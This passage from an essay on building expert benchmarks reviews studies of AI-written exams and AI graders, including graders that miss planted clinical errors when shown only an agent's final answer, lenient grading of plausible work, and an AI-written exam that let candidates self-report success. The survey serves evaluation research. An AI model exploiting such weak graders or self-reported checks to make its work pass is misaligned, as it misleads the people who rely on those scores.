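AI could take over some of this work. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had AI models write practical exams for jobs in business, management and computing, along with the answer keys and grading programs. They limited the exams to those that needed only text and no other software, which left 149 of 2,058 listed tasks (7%). Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exams, 83% passed automatic checks, compared with 78% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 16% of o3's. One rejected exam was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but it let candidates report whether they had succeeded.

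These exams are quick to make and easy to update, but they start from a list of tasks, which is the mistake the first step is meant to prevent. Human experts hadn't validated them either. Models averaged 90% on an exam about identifying the training needs of funeral home staff, and it would be worth asking a funeral director whether that exam made sense.

AI writes better test questions when it has good source material. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), AI wrote questions for 71 college courses from the instructors' materials. About 1,200 students answered them, and the questions separated stronger from weaker students about as well as expert-written ones did. But those courses already had written materials, whereas nobody had written down the ramipril cue until someone interviewed the pharmacist.

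Models can also misjudge how hard their questions are. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test.

The most promising arrangement is for AI to write drafts and experts to correct them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of language tests in Icelandic, reviewers found only 20% of the questions in one machine-translated test acceptable, while a set written by AI and corrected by people was much better. Once a pharmacist has explained the ramipril case, an AI could draft twenty more pairs with other drugs, and she could throw out the ones that would never happen. Tom Adamczewski, who builds tests at Epoch AI, guessed on the same podcast that AI doubles his speed, though he noted people are bad at estimating this.

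### AI as the grader

AI graders would save more expert time, but they need the right evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents ordering tests and medicines, then had six AI models grade the faulty and correct versions. In some faulty versions, the agent had skipped a required blood test but still gave the same final answer. Graders given only the final answer couldn't tell these cases from correct work, and they flagged 56% of the correct work as unsafe. Graders also given the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses found most of the errors and wrongly flagged only about 7% of the correct work.

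AI graders combined with a program that checked fixed rules caught 97% of the planted errors. The rate would probably be lower in real use, because the program's rules covered many of the same kinds of error that Ghafouri had planted, and it wouldn't have a rule for a problem nobody had thought of.

Agreement figures for AI graders also need correcting for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity*. On one widely used set of comparisons, 85% agreement with people corresponded to only about 0.48 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. A grader that does well on one kind of work may not do well on another. One model ranked fifth of the 21 on that set and twentieth on a different one.

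AI graders also err in different directions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes one that gave too many marks to mathematical work that looked plausible, sometimes even after identifying the student's main error. But *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a grader of legal answers that was stricter than people. It rejected an answer that people had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted one that people had rejected in only 0.9%.

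Several AI graders are not a substitute for asking people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human marks as a guide made AI graders agree more with each other, but not more with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that an AI grader may share the blind spots of the model it grades and reward fluent writing even when the facts are wrong.

*BenGER* (2026) tested whether an AI grader could replace a human one in German law. Judged against an expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini was good enough on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI. Human grading was also unreliable, since blind reviewers often gave the same answer very different marks. But someone who checked the AI grader only on old exam scripts would have concluded that it worked, and then used it to grade AI answers, where it failed.

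The hospital could still use an AI grader to point out possible problems, as long as the pharmacists wrote down their own verdicts first. If it wanted the AI to grade some checks alone, pharmacists should blindly grade a random share of those checks, including some the AI had accepted. They would have to repeat this for each new model tested, since the Center for AI Safety's AI grader for freelance work was too lenient with newer models.
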